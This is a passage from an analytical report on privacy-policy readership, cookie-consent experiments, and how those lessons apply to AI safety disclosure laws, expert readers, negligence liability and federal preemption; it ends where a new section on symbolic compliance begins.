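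Skimming a privacy policy can still take a long time. McDonald and Cranor gave 212 people one of six policies and asked them five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. After excluding 44 people with implausible times, the median person needed 23 or 24 minutes for a policy of about 2,500 words, more than twice as long as reading it straight through would take. Finding the company's street address, which was always near the end, took about six minutes.

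Privacy policies have grown longer since then. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than a million policies collected from an internet archive. The median length rose from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019, and the median reading level rose by more than a school grade between 2000 and 2019, to that of a college student. Those medians include many obscure sites with short policies. On the thousand most popular sites, the median length was 3,303 words in 2018. A fifth of all the sites also linked to at least one other privacy policy, which a conscientious reader would have to open.

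*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) found much the same in 56,416 policies, mostly from popular sites. Average length had quadrupled since 2000, with jumps when the GDPR and California's privacy act took effect. By 2021, the policies were about as hard to read as articles in the *Harvard Law Review*. Wagner concludes that these laws produced more bloated policies without substantially improving privacy. The evidence for the bloat is stronger than the evidence about privacy, because Wagner studied what companies wrote and not what they did with the data.

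### How many people open the document

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the software's licence agreement.

Bakos and colleagues (2009), in an earlier working paper on 66 of these sellers' sites, measured this with data from a research company that had recruited American households to let it record every web page they visited. In January 2007 these people made 120,545 visits to software retailers and opened the licence on 55 of those visits. They spent a median of 29 seconds on it. The average licence had 2,277 words, which takes eight to ten minutes to read.

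The study covered software licences rather than privacy policies, and it excluded companies that made buyers click "I agree" beside the text. Still, this was a good place to look for readers, because buyers could open the licence with one click and a rival's with a few more, and the terms determined what they could do with a product they were about to pay for.

To find out what people would miss, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. According to WTOP's *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices* (2016), the participants were students who thought their university was working with the company and wanted them to try the site before its launch.

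In the NameDrop study, three-quarters of participants pressed a "quick join" button that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and to take a first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of participants missed these clauses.

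This was a harder test than most people face. The students' university appeared to endorse the service, and judging by normal reading speeds, the privacy policy must have contained about 8,000 words, more than twice the average that Wagner found for 2019. The few students who refused to join had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted. Reading the terms may have put them off, or they may have read for longer because they were already wary.

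Readership varies with the setting. *Improving consumer comprehension*, a Behavioural Insights Team report for the British government, mentions earlier studies in which between less than 1 per cent and about 20 per cent of people opened terms or privacy policies. These figures count people who opened a document, which takes less effort than reading it.

### Do simpler notices help?

Clearer notices should help if length and jargon are the obstacle. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested this in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* with a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject where most people would care who saw their answers. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. One version followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable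 type, and another followed none of them. A control group saw a blank screen.

The policy stated that the organisers would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and take no particular care to protect them. Even the clearest version had little or no effect on how well people understood the policy, what they expected their rights to be, or how much they revealed. People said they were happy with the policy, including those who had seen a blank screen instead.

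Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, which might make readers suspicious of the result. The two researchers anticipated this suspicion and circulated a draft of the paper before they had any data.

Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler ran a related experiment, described in the same University of Chicago article. They showed 1,441 Americans extracts from Google's policy on scanning email and Facebook's on recognising faces. Some read older wording that had been criticised as too vague, and others read newer, explicit wording. Participants appeared to read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to whether they thought they had authorised the practice. Strahilevitz argues that lawyers look at the words, while other people rely on what they already believe companies are allowed to do. So even careful reading may not inform people in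 the way the law depends on.

Other researchers are more hopeful about design. The Behavioural Insights Team's 2019 literature review lists promising techniques, including telling people how long a document takes to read and using summary tables or icons. Some of these may well work for a short contract, but none would make it practical to read the policies of 1,462 websites.

In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that critics had judged notice by its written form and should study other forms before giving up on it. For example, the shutter sound on a phone camera warns people that someone is taking their picture, and a formal-looking website may make visitors more cautious about sharing personal details. Calo called this "visceral" notice because people learn from using a product, without having to read anything.

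Ben-Shahar and Chilton's results do not refute Calo, because all six notices they tested were text. But a camera's shutter sound works because people hear it while they can still turn away, and they hear nothing when a company sells the photograph three years later. Visceral notice would help even less with catastrophic risk from AI, because ordinary use of a chatbot does not show people whether the model could help someone else make a weapon.

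### What chatbot users would have to read

The privacy policies of AI chatbots have the same problems as earlier privacy notices. King and colleagues examined the policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025. To find the rules on chats, they started with each company's main policy and followed its links. Where that was not specific enough, they opened an account and collected the documents linked from the sign-up pages and settings. Some of these documents were FAQ pages. OpenAI relied on at least six separate policies.

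The researchers could say only that four of the six companies "appear" to include children's chats in training, and they had to hedge their finding about training by default in the same way. They found that some companies keep chats indefinitely. They studied the documents, not the users, so their work does not show how many people read these policies. But if specialists with a systematic method could not settle some basic facts about the companies' practices, an ordinary user who read every policy would be unlikely to do better.

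### Can a few careful readers protect everyone else?

Defenders of standard contracts argue that a minority of customers who read the fine print can protect those who don't. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde gave the best-known version of this "informed minority" hypothesis in 1979, and Bakos and colleagues set it out in detail. A seller that cannot tell which customers read the contract has to offer everyone the same terms. If enough readers would walk away from bad terms, the seller makes more money by offering good ones, which also benefits customers who never read the contract.

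A simple version shows how much depends on "enough". Suppose that a fraction *r* of customers read the contract, and that all of them will leave if they find an unfair clause. A fair clause costs the seller *c* per customer, and each sale otherwise earns a profit of *m*. The seller does better with the fair clause only if

*c* < *r* × *m*

A seller that makes a $30 profit on each sale will accept a fair clause that costs up to $10 per customer if a third of customers read the terms, but only up to 6 cents if two in 1,000 do.

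In one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, a third of shoppers are informed. Bakos and colleagues found that only about two in 1,000 read the terms. They did a similar calculation using an estimate of what one favourable term, maintenance and support, really costs sellers. They concluded that sellers would lose less money if every reader went elsewhere than if they offered the term. They think this would probably hold even if readers were ten to a hundred times more common.

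The same arithmetic looks no better for privacy. McDonald and Cranor reported that a full record of someone's browsing sold for about 40 cents a month, or $4.80 a year. If two customers in 1,000 read privacy policies and leave when they dislike them, a company would gain by not selling browsing records only if each customer was worth more than $2,400 a year to it. The price is old and the share of readers is based on software shoppers, but the $2,400 figure would have to be far too high for the theory to hold.

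The theory also depends on readers acting on what they read. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* tested this with data on software shoppers and found that those who read the licence were equally likely to buy the product regardless of how one-sided the terms were. Displaying the licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it.

In this market, too few shoppers read the licences to pressure sellers into offering better terms. That doesn't prove the contracts are unfair, because sellers may behave well to protect their reputations, as Bakos and colleagues point out. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which suggests that they save their attention for sellers they have less reason to trust.

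A few expert readers can have influence because it does not depend on their own purchases. A newspaper can warn a million customers about one bad contract, and a regulator can sue the company. Privacy policies have such readers. *USA Today* criticized American Express's notice in 2001, and companies, industry laboratories and academics had sent Amos and colleagues more than 80 requests for access to their collection of policies.

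Their own work shows what such readers can find. They compared the policies with independent measurements of online tracking. An earlier study had found web beacons, small hidden images that let another company record a visit, on about 95 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites. Only 26 per cent of the policies in their 2019 sample mentioned them. The two figures cover different groups of sites, and some sites may leave the explanation to the tracking company's own policy, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many sites were not disclosing their beacons.

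But the collection covers more than 130,000 websites. Software can find which of those privacy policies lack a particular phrase, but someone then has to find out what each company does, and no regulator or newspaper can do that for thousands of sites. The number of companies has limited expert reading of privacy policies.

### Who reads AI safety documents

Even a large informed minority of customers would do little about catastrophic risk. The informed-minority theory assumes that bad terms hurt the buyer, who then has a reason to switch. Someone who learns that a chatbot could help terrorists gains almost no protection by switching, because terrorists can still use it. Some customers might leave on principle, and a business might worry about being associated with a disaster. But the AI laws have to rely mainly on intermediaries, the expert readers who interpret disclosures for others.

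AI safety documents already have several kinds of readers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments. Journalists and academics read system cards when companies release new models. Investors have a financial reason to look for signs of future lawsuits or bans, though they may care more about a company's legal exposure than about harm to outsiders. These readers differ greatly in what information they can access and what action they can take.

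| Reader | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, academics and watchdogs | Published documents, with redactions, and leaks | Publish criticism; complain to the authorities |
| Investors | Published documents and company accounts | Question managers; sell or refuse to invest |
| Outside evaluators | Published documents, plus whatever the company agrees to share | Run their own tests if they have access; publish a review |
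| California's Attorney General | Published documents and whistleblowers' reports | Sue over false statements and broken commitments |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly internal-use summaries and incident reports | Pass incident reports to other parts of government |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Unredacted documents | Report whether the company complied |
| EU AI Office | Full frameworks and model reports | Demand more information; test models; fine companies; restrict or recall models |

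None of the readers in the top half of the table can compel a company to answer a question. The readers with legal powers are all in government, except the auditors, whom the developers will hire and pay.

### A few weeks' reading

AI safety documents are far longer than privacy policies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is about 120 pages long. At two minutes a page, it takes about four hours to read.

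There are not many such documents, though. If thirteen companies each published a framework and four transparency reports a year, and each document took four hours to read, one person could read all 65 in 260 hours, slightly more than the 244 hours McDonald and Cranor calculated for privacy policies. But each internet user would have had to read the privacy policies separately, for a national total of 54 billion hours, while one analyst could read the AI documents on everyone's behalf in six or seven weeks.

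These numbers are rough. Some of the thirteen companies may fall below the legal thresholds, many documents are shorter than 120 pages, and a busy developer may release more than four models a year. But a small team could manage the workload under any reasonable estimate. The FTC's 1998 website survey took forty people two weeks, and the same effort would allow more than a week of one person's time for each of these 65 documents.

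Judging an AI safety document takes much longer than reading it. A report might state that a model gave novices no significant help with a biological weapon. To assess that claim, a reader has to know who the novices were, what other help they had, how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers, and whether the task resembled a real step in making a weapon. Assessing it requires a biologist and someone who understands AI testing, and assessing a cybersecurity claim in the same report requires a different expert.

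### What a team of expert readers has found

A Stanford-led team of academics has done this kind of reading since 2023. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index rates the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build many products. The team checks each developer against 100 indicators and gives it a score out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports the results of the first two rounds, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports those of the third.

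| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | The same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised, with a higher standard for several |

The average score fell by 18 points in the third edition, but this average and the previous one do not measure the same thing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, required more useful disclosures for some of the old ones, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The new companies may have pulled the average down, and the stricter scoring probably lowered other scores.

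Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta was already in the index, so the addition of new companies cannot explain its fall. Stricter marking may explain some of it, but Stanford HAI also says that individual companies have become significantly less transparent. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide incentives.

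If that is right, expert readers are not enough to create steady pressure on companies to disclose more. The index gave companies public scores that any journalist could quote, and several years of scoring did not create that pressure. A low score carries no penalty, and a customer choosing a chatbot has little reason to care about it.

The third edition came out a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it describes what companies disclosed when disclosure was mostly voluntary. It also covers more than safety. For example, one of the original indicators was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid data labelers. In 2025 companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports do not have to cover either, so a company could comply fully with the law and still score badly.

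The index shows that a small group of outsiders can read every leading developer's disclosures and put them in a comparable form. It also shows how small the group is, since its contact author, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead writer of the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned before SB 53.

### Formats and access

The Stanford team can compare companies because it asks the same 100 questions about each one. The state laws allow some comparison by requiring frameworks to cover ten topics, but two companies may both promise to stop at a "high" level of risk and mean different things by "high".

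Illinois hopes that machine-readable risk summaries will make the checking easier. Privacy law has a discouraging precedent. Under the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a technical standard of the early 2000s, a website would publish its privacy policy as code, and the user's browser would compare it with the user's own preferences. Wagner explains that few sites adopted P3P because no law required it, that many of the coded policies contained errors that nobody fixed, and that nobody could verify that the code matched the written policy or what the site did.

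Illinois has avoided the first problem by making its format compulsory for large developers, and audits may catch some of the errors. Comparison will still be difficult unless companies report the same measurements. A computer can compare two companies' results on the same test in a second, but if they ran different tests, the reader has to judge each result separately.

Lack of access limits outside readers more than format does. An outsider who has only the published report cannot tell whether the company ran a test and left out the result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended supplementing publication with whistleblower protections and a safe harbour for outside evaluators, meaning protection from legal or other retaliation for testing models in good faith. SB 53 protects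 whistleblowers but has no safe harbour, so an evaluator who wants to go beyond the published documents usually needs the developer's permission, which the developer can refuse if it disliked an earlier review.

### What would overload the readers

Expert readers can manage the reading because the laws place their heaviest duties on a few companies. The $500 million revenue threshold does more to keep that number small than the computing threshold, which more companies will be able to exceed as computing power gets cheaper. A legislature that lowered the revenue threshold to cover a dangerous small company would also give the expert readers more to read. The EU's rules are broader, and its AI Office already has more than thirty providers to question.

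AI safety documents may also become harder to use as they grow longer. Wagner cites research on the effect of the GDPR, which found that the average privacy policy grew from 2,145 words in 2016 to 3,603 in May 2018, when the regulation took effect. AI developers have a similar incentive to write more, because regulators can punish misleading statements. Cautious lawyers will qualify every claim, which will make the few sentences that matter harder to find.

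Software can help experts read long documents. Working alone, Wagner used machine learning to classify the contents of tens of thousands of policies, and current language models can summarise a system card and compare it with the previous version in minutes. This saves time, especially for journalists and small watchdogs. But software does not supply missing test results, and companies can use the same tools to produce more pages.

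It is harder to increase the number of people who read AI safety documents. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists two decisions among the first that California faces: how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Both affect readers' workload. A vague framework gives readers nothing to check, while a very detailed one takes days to assess. Many minor incident reports could also occupy the same officials who are supposed to read the quarterly summaries.

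A shortage of expert readers could also go unnoticed. So few bank customers opted out that it was clear they had ignored their notices, but the public would have no similar sign that an overworked official had filed a quarterly summary unread.

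## What consent permits, and whether AI disclosure gives similar legal cover

An unread privacy notice still has legal effect. In 2001, a bank could share a customer's data with outside marketers if the customer didn't respond to its notice, whether or not they had read it. Most people will never read an AI safety document either. Whether that matters depends partly on whether publishing the document gives the developer similar permission.

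### How consent turns a notice into permission

The philosopher Heidi Hurd called consent "moral magic" because it can turn "a trespass into a dinner party". Only the host's permission differs. The law professor Daniel Solove uses the phrase in *Murky Consent* (2024), his article on consent in privacy law. A company states how it wants to use personal data, the customer agrees or stays silent, and a use that might have been wrongful becomes legitimate.

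In Europe, a company needs a legal ground to process data, and consent is one of them. In the United States, no general law forbids most uses of data, but a notice helps protect the company because the FTC can hardly call a practice deceptive if the company described it and the customer kept using the service. Notices protect customers less. Solove notes that only a handful of customers have sued companies for breaking a privacy notice as if it were a contract, and that most of those cases faltered.

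### Solove's case against privacy self-management

Solove calls this system "privacy self-management". The law gives people rights to be told, to agree and to refuse, then leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits. It sets no standard for which uses of data are good or bad, so Solove objects that consent legitimises nearly any use. His best-known statement of the argument is *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013). Part of the argument concerns people's limited knowledge and attention, but the more interesting part concerns problems that would remain even if everyone were well informed and rational.

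One problem with consent is the number of decisions it requires. Someone might manage their privacy well with one company, but thousands of companies hold data about them. Solove has studied privacy for more than twenty-five years and writes that he still cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge a single company properly, he would have to question its engineers, read its contracts with other firms and inspect its security.

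Harm also builds up over time. Suppose a shop offers a customer a 10 per cent discount for letting it track what she looks at on its website. She gets the discount at once, but the harm depends on what she browses over the following years, what other data the shop combines with it and what an algorithm infers from the combination. She can't know any of this when she clicks, and each later request will look just as harmless.

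People's choices about their data also affect others. Algorithms find patterns across a whole data set, so data from people who agree helps a company make guesses about people who refused. Solove concludes that privacy's costs and benefits have to be added up across society, which no individual deciding about one website can do.

The obvious remedy is for governments to decide which uses of data to allow. Solove thinks this would take too many choices away from people, some of whom gladly trade their data for free services. He calls this the "consent dilemma", and in 2024 he proposed a way around it. Lawmakers should stop trying to make consent genuine, accept that it is mostly a fiction, and give it less power. "Murky consent" would be a weak licence that a regulator or court could strike down, and a company relying on it would have four duties:

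- to ask in a way that suits the risk, without trickery;
- to respect people's reasonable expectations about their data;
- to put their interests before its own;
- to avoid unreasonable risk to them or to society.

A company that wanted to train an AI model on its customers' data could not do so just by adding a sentence to its privacy notice, as many can now. If customers would not reasonably expect that use, their consent would not cover it, whether they had ticked a box or merely failed to object.

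Solove also argues that asking people to opt in can make matters worse. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, so a company relying on it has some reason to be careful. Once the company has recorded people's clicks, it has "documented express consent" and may feel entitled to do more. Solove presents this as a risk but doesn't measure it.

His proposal would shift most of the work from customers to regulators, who would have to decide case by case what was reasonable. He wants companies to be uncertain about the limits, and concedes that weak enforcement would make the duties ineffective. That is a serious weakness, because the FTC had few staff even to check whether privacy notices existed. But experiments with cookie banners support much of his diagnosis, which does not depend on the remedy.

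### What the cookie-banner experiments found

Since a 2009 amendment, EU law has required websites to get consent before storing cookies that a service does not strictly need. The GDPR then raised the standard by requiring consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. By mid-2018 about 62 per cent of popular European websites displayed a cookie notice.

For *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments on a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019 to find out how the design of these notices affects visitors' answers. The site's 82,890 visitors did not know they were taking part. The software assigned each of them one version of the banner and recorded what they clicked.

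In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) studied a much smaller group but followed it across the web. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that displayed a consent pop-up on every fourth page they visited. Each person responded to eight pop-up designs, four times each. The researchers chose Americans so that real European consent banners would not interfere.

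| Change to the banner | People in the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Place it at the bottom left instead of in a bar across the top | 14,135 visitors, across six positions | Share who responded rose from 2.9% to 37.1% |
| Tick the boxes for every category of cookie in advance | 2,619 visitors who submitted a choice | Share accepting everything rose from 0.16% to 83.55% |
| Write "collects your data" instead of "uses cookies" | 32,225 visitors | Slightly fewer people made a choice |
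| Remove "reject all" from the first page | 40 participants | Acceptance rose by 22 to 23 percentage points |
| List purposes or companies on the first page | 40 participants | Acceptance fell by 8 to 20 points |
| Block the page until the person answers | 40 participants | No effect on acceptance, but fewer people ignored the pop-up |

The result for ticked boxes is the most striking, but the percentages leave out most visitors, who ignored the banner. Among those who submitted a choice, 2 of 1,239 accepted every category when the boxes started empty, compared with about 1,153 of 1,380 when they started ticked. Both groups were visitors to the same website and were asked about the same cookies. Data from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other sites, showed a similar gap across 2,000 websites, with 5.6 per cent acceptance for empty boxes and 98.8 per cent for ticked ones.

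Neither figure measures how many people were willing to be tracked. Most visitors submitted the options the banner had preselected, so the company that designed the banner largely chose the answer. In Utz and colleagues' third experiment, a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on what people did, which is consistent with research showing that few people open privacy policies.

The experiment on the missing refusal button has more limitations. Its participants were mostly young and university-educated, many were recruited through a computer science mailing list, and some saw certain designs more often than others. Nouwens and colleagues regard this sample as close to a best case, since such people should understand the pop-ups better than average. Yet in 93 per cent of interactions, participants never went past the first page. Moving the refusal button to a second page therefore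 hid it from most of them, and some participants said the pop-up had forced them to accept.

EU law forbids most of these tricks. Regulators require refusal to be as easy as acceptance, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. Nouwens and colleagues checked compliance on 680 popular British sites that used consent banners from one of the five leading suppliers. They applied three minimum tests: the visitor must take a clear action to agree, rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box may start ticked. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites passed all three. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as agreement.

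These figures date from September 2019, and banners may have improved since. Most of these companies were then collecting consents that would not have survived a legal challenge, but they could still use the data until someone brought one.

### Consent fatigue and Europe's cookie reform

People who answer too many consent requests stop thinking about them, which is called consent fatigue. Solove points out that the more privacy law relies on consent, the less reliable consent becomes. This makes consent unusual among legal protections. European data protection authorities have acknowledged the problem, which they call "click fatigue", and left it to companies to solve.

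Utz and colleagues asked visitors why they had clicked. Of the 61 people who answered, 44 said the banner annoyed them, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, and 11 wanted to protect their privacy; they could give more than one reason. Only a tiny share of visitors took the survey, so the proportions are a rough guide at best. The researchers also asked what visitors expected to happen if they pressed "decline". Of 94 people, 28 expected to lose access to the site, and 12 thought it would collect their data anyway.

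The European Commission proposed a remedy on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Article 88a would keep consent as the general rule but allow a short list of low-risk uses without it, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. After a refusal, a website would also have to wait six months before asking again. Under Article 88b, people would set their preferences once, and their browser would automatically send those preferences to every site.

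Business groups opposed Article 88b. A joint statement of trade associations, published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026), conceded that banners had caused "widespread consent fatigue" but argued that requests in the browser might be just as numerous and would undermine the GDPR's standard for consent. The argument about the consent standard has some merit, because the GDPR requires consent to a specific purpose and a general "yes" in a browser menu isn't specific. That problem doesn't apply to a blanket refusal, and Solove, who doubts that software can weigh privacy risks for people, accepts that such a refusal is easy to automate. It is unclear from the German experiments how many people would choose to refuse everything. More visitors accepted cookies than declined them when the banner offered two equally prominent buttons, but almost nobody accepted everything when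 the boxes started empty.

EU member states, negotiating through the Council, removed Article 88b from their text of 18 June 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reported that they did so after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role. Max Schrems of the campaign group noyb said the tracking industry was "terrified of consumers being able to simply say 'no'".

On 21 October the Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Member states want fewer cookie banners, "but not too few", as Tomas Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The position places no duty on browsers and is not yet law. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), after which the two institutions must negotiate a compromise.

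The same Council text would let companies develop and run AI systems using personal data without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest. Many already do this, but KIberblick notes that the practice is legally disputed. The change would spare people another set of pop-ups, but it would also remove a chance to refuse. They would be left with the right to object and any limits regulators place on the company's interest.

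### Does publishing a framework permit anything?

Unlike consent to a cookie banner, disclosure under the frontier AI laws gives a company no new legal freedom. Before SB 53, a company could lawfully release a powerful model in California without publishing anything about catastrophic risk, and now it must publish. If a company writes in its framework that it will accept a high risk that its model will help terrorists, publishing that statement doesn't mean anyone has agreed to bear the risk.

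New York comes closest to requiring a licence, because large developers will need a disclosure statement on file to operate there. But filing one is more like registration, since no official has to judge the model safe.

Consent could not justify catastrophic risk, because most of the victims would never have used the product. Solove has several objections to privacy consent, but his argument about effects on other people would be enough on its own here. Even his weakened form of consent would be invalid where it created an unreasonable risk to society.

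So the AI laws avoid one failure of privacy notice and consent, which is treating an ignored notice as permission. Disclosure can still protect a company indirectly, through the courts or Congress, or because legislators believe they have dealt with the problem.

### A framework as evidence of reasonable care

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, but people injured by an AI model may still sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. The developer can use its published framework to argue that it did take reasonable care. It can tell the jury that it identified the risk in advance, adopted and followed the safeguards it had published, and did everything the state required.

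American courts usually treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof, because a statute may set only a minimum. They treat common industry practice the same way. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

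An AI developer could lose in court on the same reasoning if every company's framework omitted an obvious precaution. In practice, though, the framework might still help the developer a good deal. Jurors cannot easily judge how hard a company should have tried to get dangerous answers out of its own model, and few experts work outside the industry. If the leading developers all describe similar tests, those tests will look like the natural standard, even though the companies chose them.

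The framework can also hurt the company that wrote it. If a developer promised a safeguard and skipped it, the plaintiff can use the framework as a written standard and as evidence that the company knew about the danger. Without it, the plaintiff would have to search the company's internal records for both. This risk gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, which makes them weaker evidence that the company took care.

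On balance, this is much less protection than consent provides. A privacy notice and a click can block a customer's complaint, while a framework is only one piece of evidence among many. Its weight depends on the judge and jury, and no court has yet settled the question for frontier AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may offer an early indication. Solove's warning to privacy regulators also applies to judges. If they defer to companies about what is reasonable, companies can satisfy a duty of care just by producing paperwork.

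### A federal law that overrides the states

Congress could give developers far stronger protection through preemption, which means passing a federal law that displaces state law on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. The bank notices under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act were useless, but the act set a floor, so states could give bank customers greater protection.

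A law meant to inform consumers can also protect companies from some lawsuits if it bars states from requiring more disclosure, as happened with cigarette warnings. Congress required a health warning on every packet in 1965 and barred the states from requiring a different one. In 1969 it extended the bar to state requirements about smoking and health in advertising. When a smoker's family sued, the Supreme Court held in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) that the 1969 law blocked claims that the companies should have put more warnings in advertisements after it took effect. The law did not block claims of fraud or broken promises.

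An AI law could repeat this if it required developers to publish a framework and barred states from requiring anything more. The danger is greater if the ban covers court judgments as well as statutes. In *Cipollone*, the federal ban on state "requirements" covered some lawsuits for damages, because an award of damages also regulates a company's conduct.

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome and set a single national standard. Several proposals have followed, including the Great American AI Act, a draft released on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill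 Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

The draft federal bill would require more than disclosure. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Illinois will require only one a year. House Democrats still opposed the proposal within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

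The three-year freeze would probably cover much of SB 53 and its successors, but its effect on negligence suits is less clear. Negligence law applies to tugboat operators and surgeons as well as AI companies, so a court might find that it does not "target" AI development. Developers would argue that it does, and clearer wording in the final text could settle the question.

Senators have discussed a stronger law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill too would override state AI laws. Reuters's sources were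 two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. In mid-September, the senators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

If Congress passed something like the Senate plan, developers would lose more freedom than they gained. California's legislature dropped a ban on releasing dangerous models when it moved from SB 1047 to SB 53, and the Senate plan would restore much of that idea nationwide. Whether a preemption bill protects the public or the industry therefore depends on which duties replace the state duties it removes.

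There are good reasons to want one national rule. A company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so it can't build a separate version with safeguards for California. A catastrophe would also affect other states, and it is odd for California's legislature to decide how much of that risk people in Ohio should bear. The federal government knows far more about biological and nuclear weapons than any state emergency agency, and the Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers. Few experts are available, so if several states compete to hire them, each may end up with a weak office. A single federal office could also require every company to report in the same format, which would make companies easier to compare.

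The complaint that state laws conflict is weaker at present because the three laws are so similar. Their small differences have also been useful. If a ceiling on state requirements had been in force since 2025, Illinois could not have revived independent audits.

Congress could keep most of the benefits of both by setting a floor. If it sets a ceiling instead, it could at least delay overriding state rules until the federal duties are in force and an agency has the staff to enforce them. Otherwise there would be a period, possibly a long one, with no state rules and no enforced federal rules.

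### Disclosure in place of a safety standard

Disclosure can also protect companies without changing anyone's legal rights. A legislature that passes a transparency law can tell voters it has acted, and may then lose interest in the harder question of how safe a model must be.

The public may also mistake disclosure for protection. In a Pew survey cited by Solove, 52 per cent of people wrongly believed that a privacy policy "ensures" that a company keeps their information confidential. The mere existence of the policy reassured them, a risk that worried Leary at the FTC in 2000. Similarly, someone who hears that an AI company has published a safety framework under state law could easily assume that the state has approved it, though SB 53 doesn't require any official to do so.

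Seventeen years after the EU began requiring consent for cookies, its institutions are still negotiating over how websites should ask, how often, and whether browsers can send users' choices automatically. These questions are reasonable if consent is the right tool, but they have taken up time that legislators could have spent deciding which kinds of tracking to ban. Something similar could happen with AI if a future legislature focuses on the length and format of frameworks.

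So far, American legislators have not treated disclosure as sufficient. Illinois has added audits, House members have proposed more frequent ones, and senators are discussing a power to block models. The serious incidents of summer 2026 probably explain some of this activity, which may fade if nothing comparable happens for a few years. Congress did not pass the binding privacy rules that the FTC requested in 2000.

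## Compliance on paper: privacy programmes, hiring audits and training-data summaries

An AI developer sued for negligence could show the jury its safety framework as evidence that it took care. American employers have used anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures this way in discrimination cases for decades, and judges have often accepted them without asking whether they worked. Research on those cases is the best available evidence on how symbolic compliance develops and why courts accept it. Two AI disclosure rules, one on hiring software and one on training data, are now old enough that there is evidence on compliance with them too.

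### How paperwork came to count as obedience

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman asks why so much workplace inequality survived fifty years of civil rights law. Her explanation begins with vague legislation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers but does not define discrimination or tell them how to prevent it.

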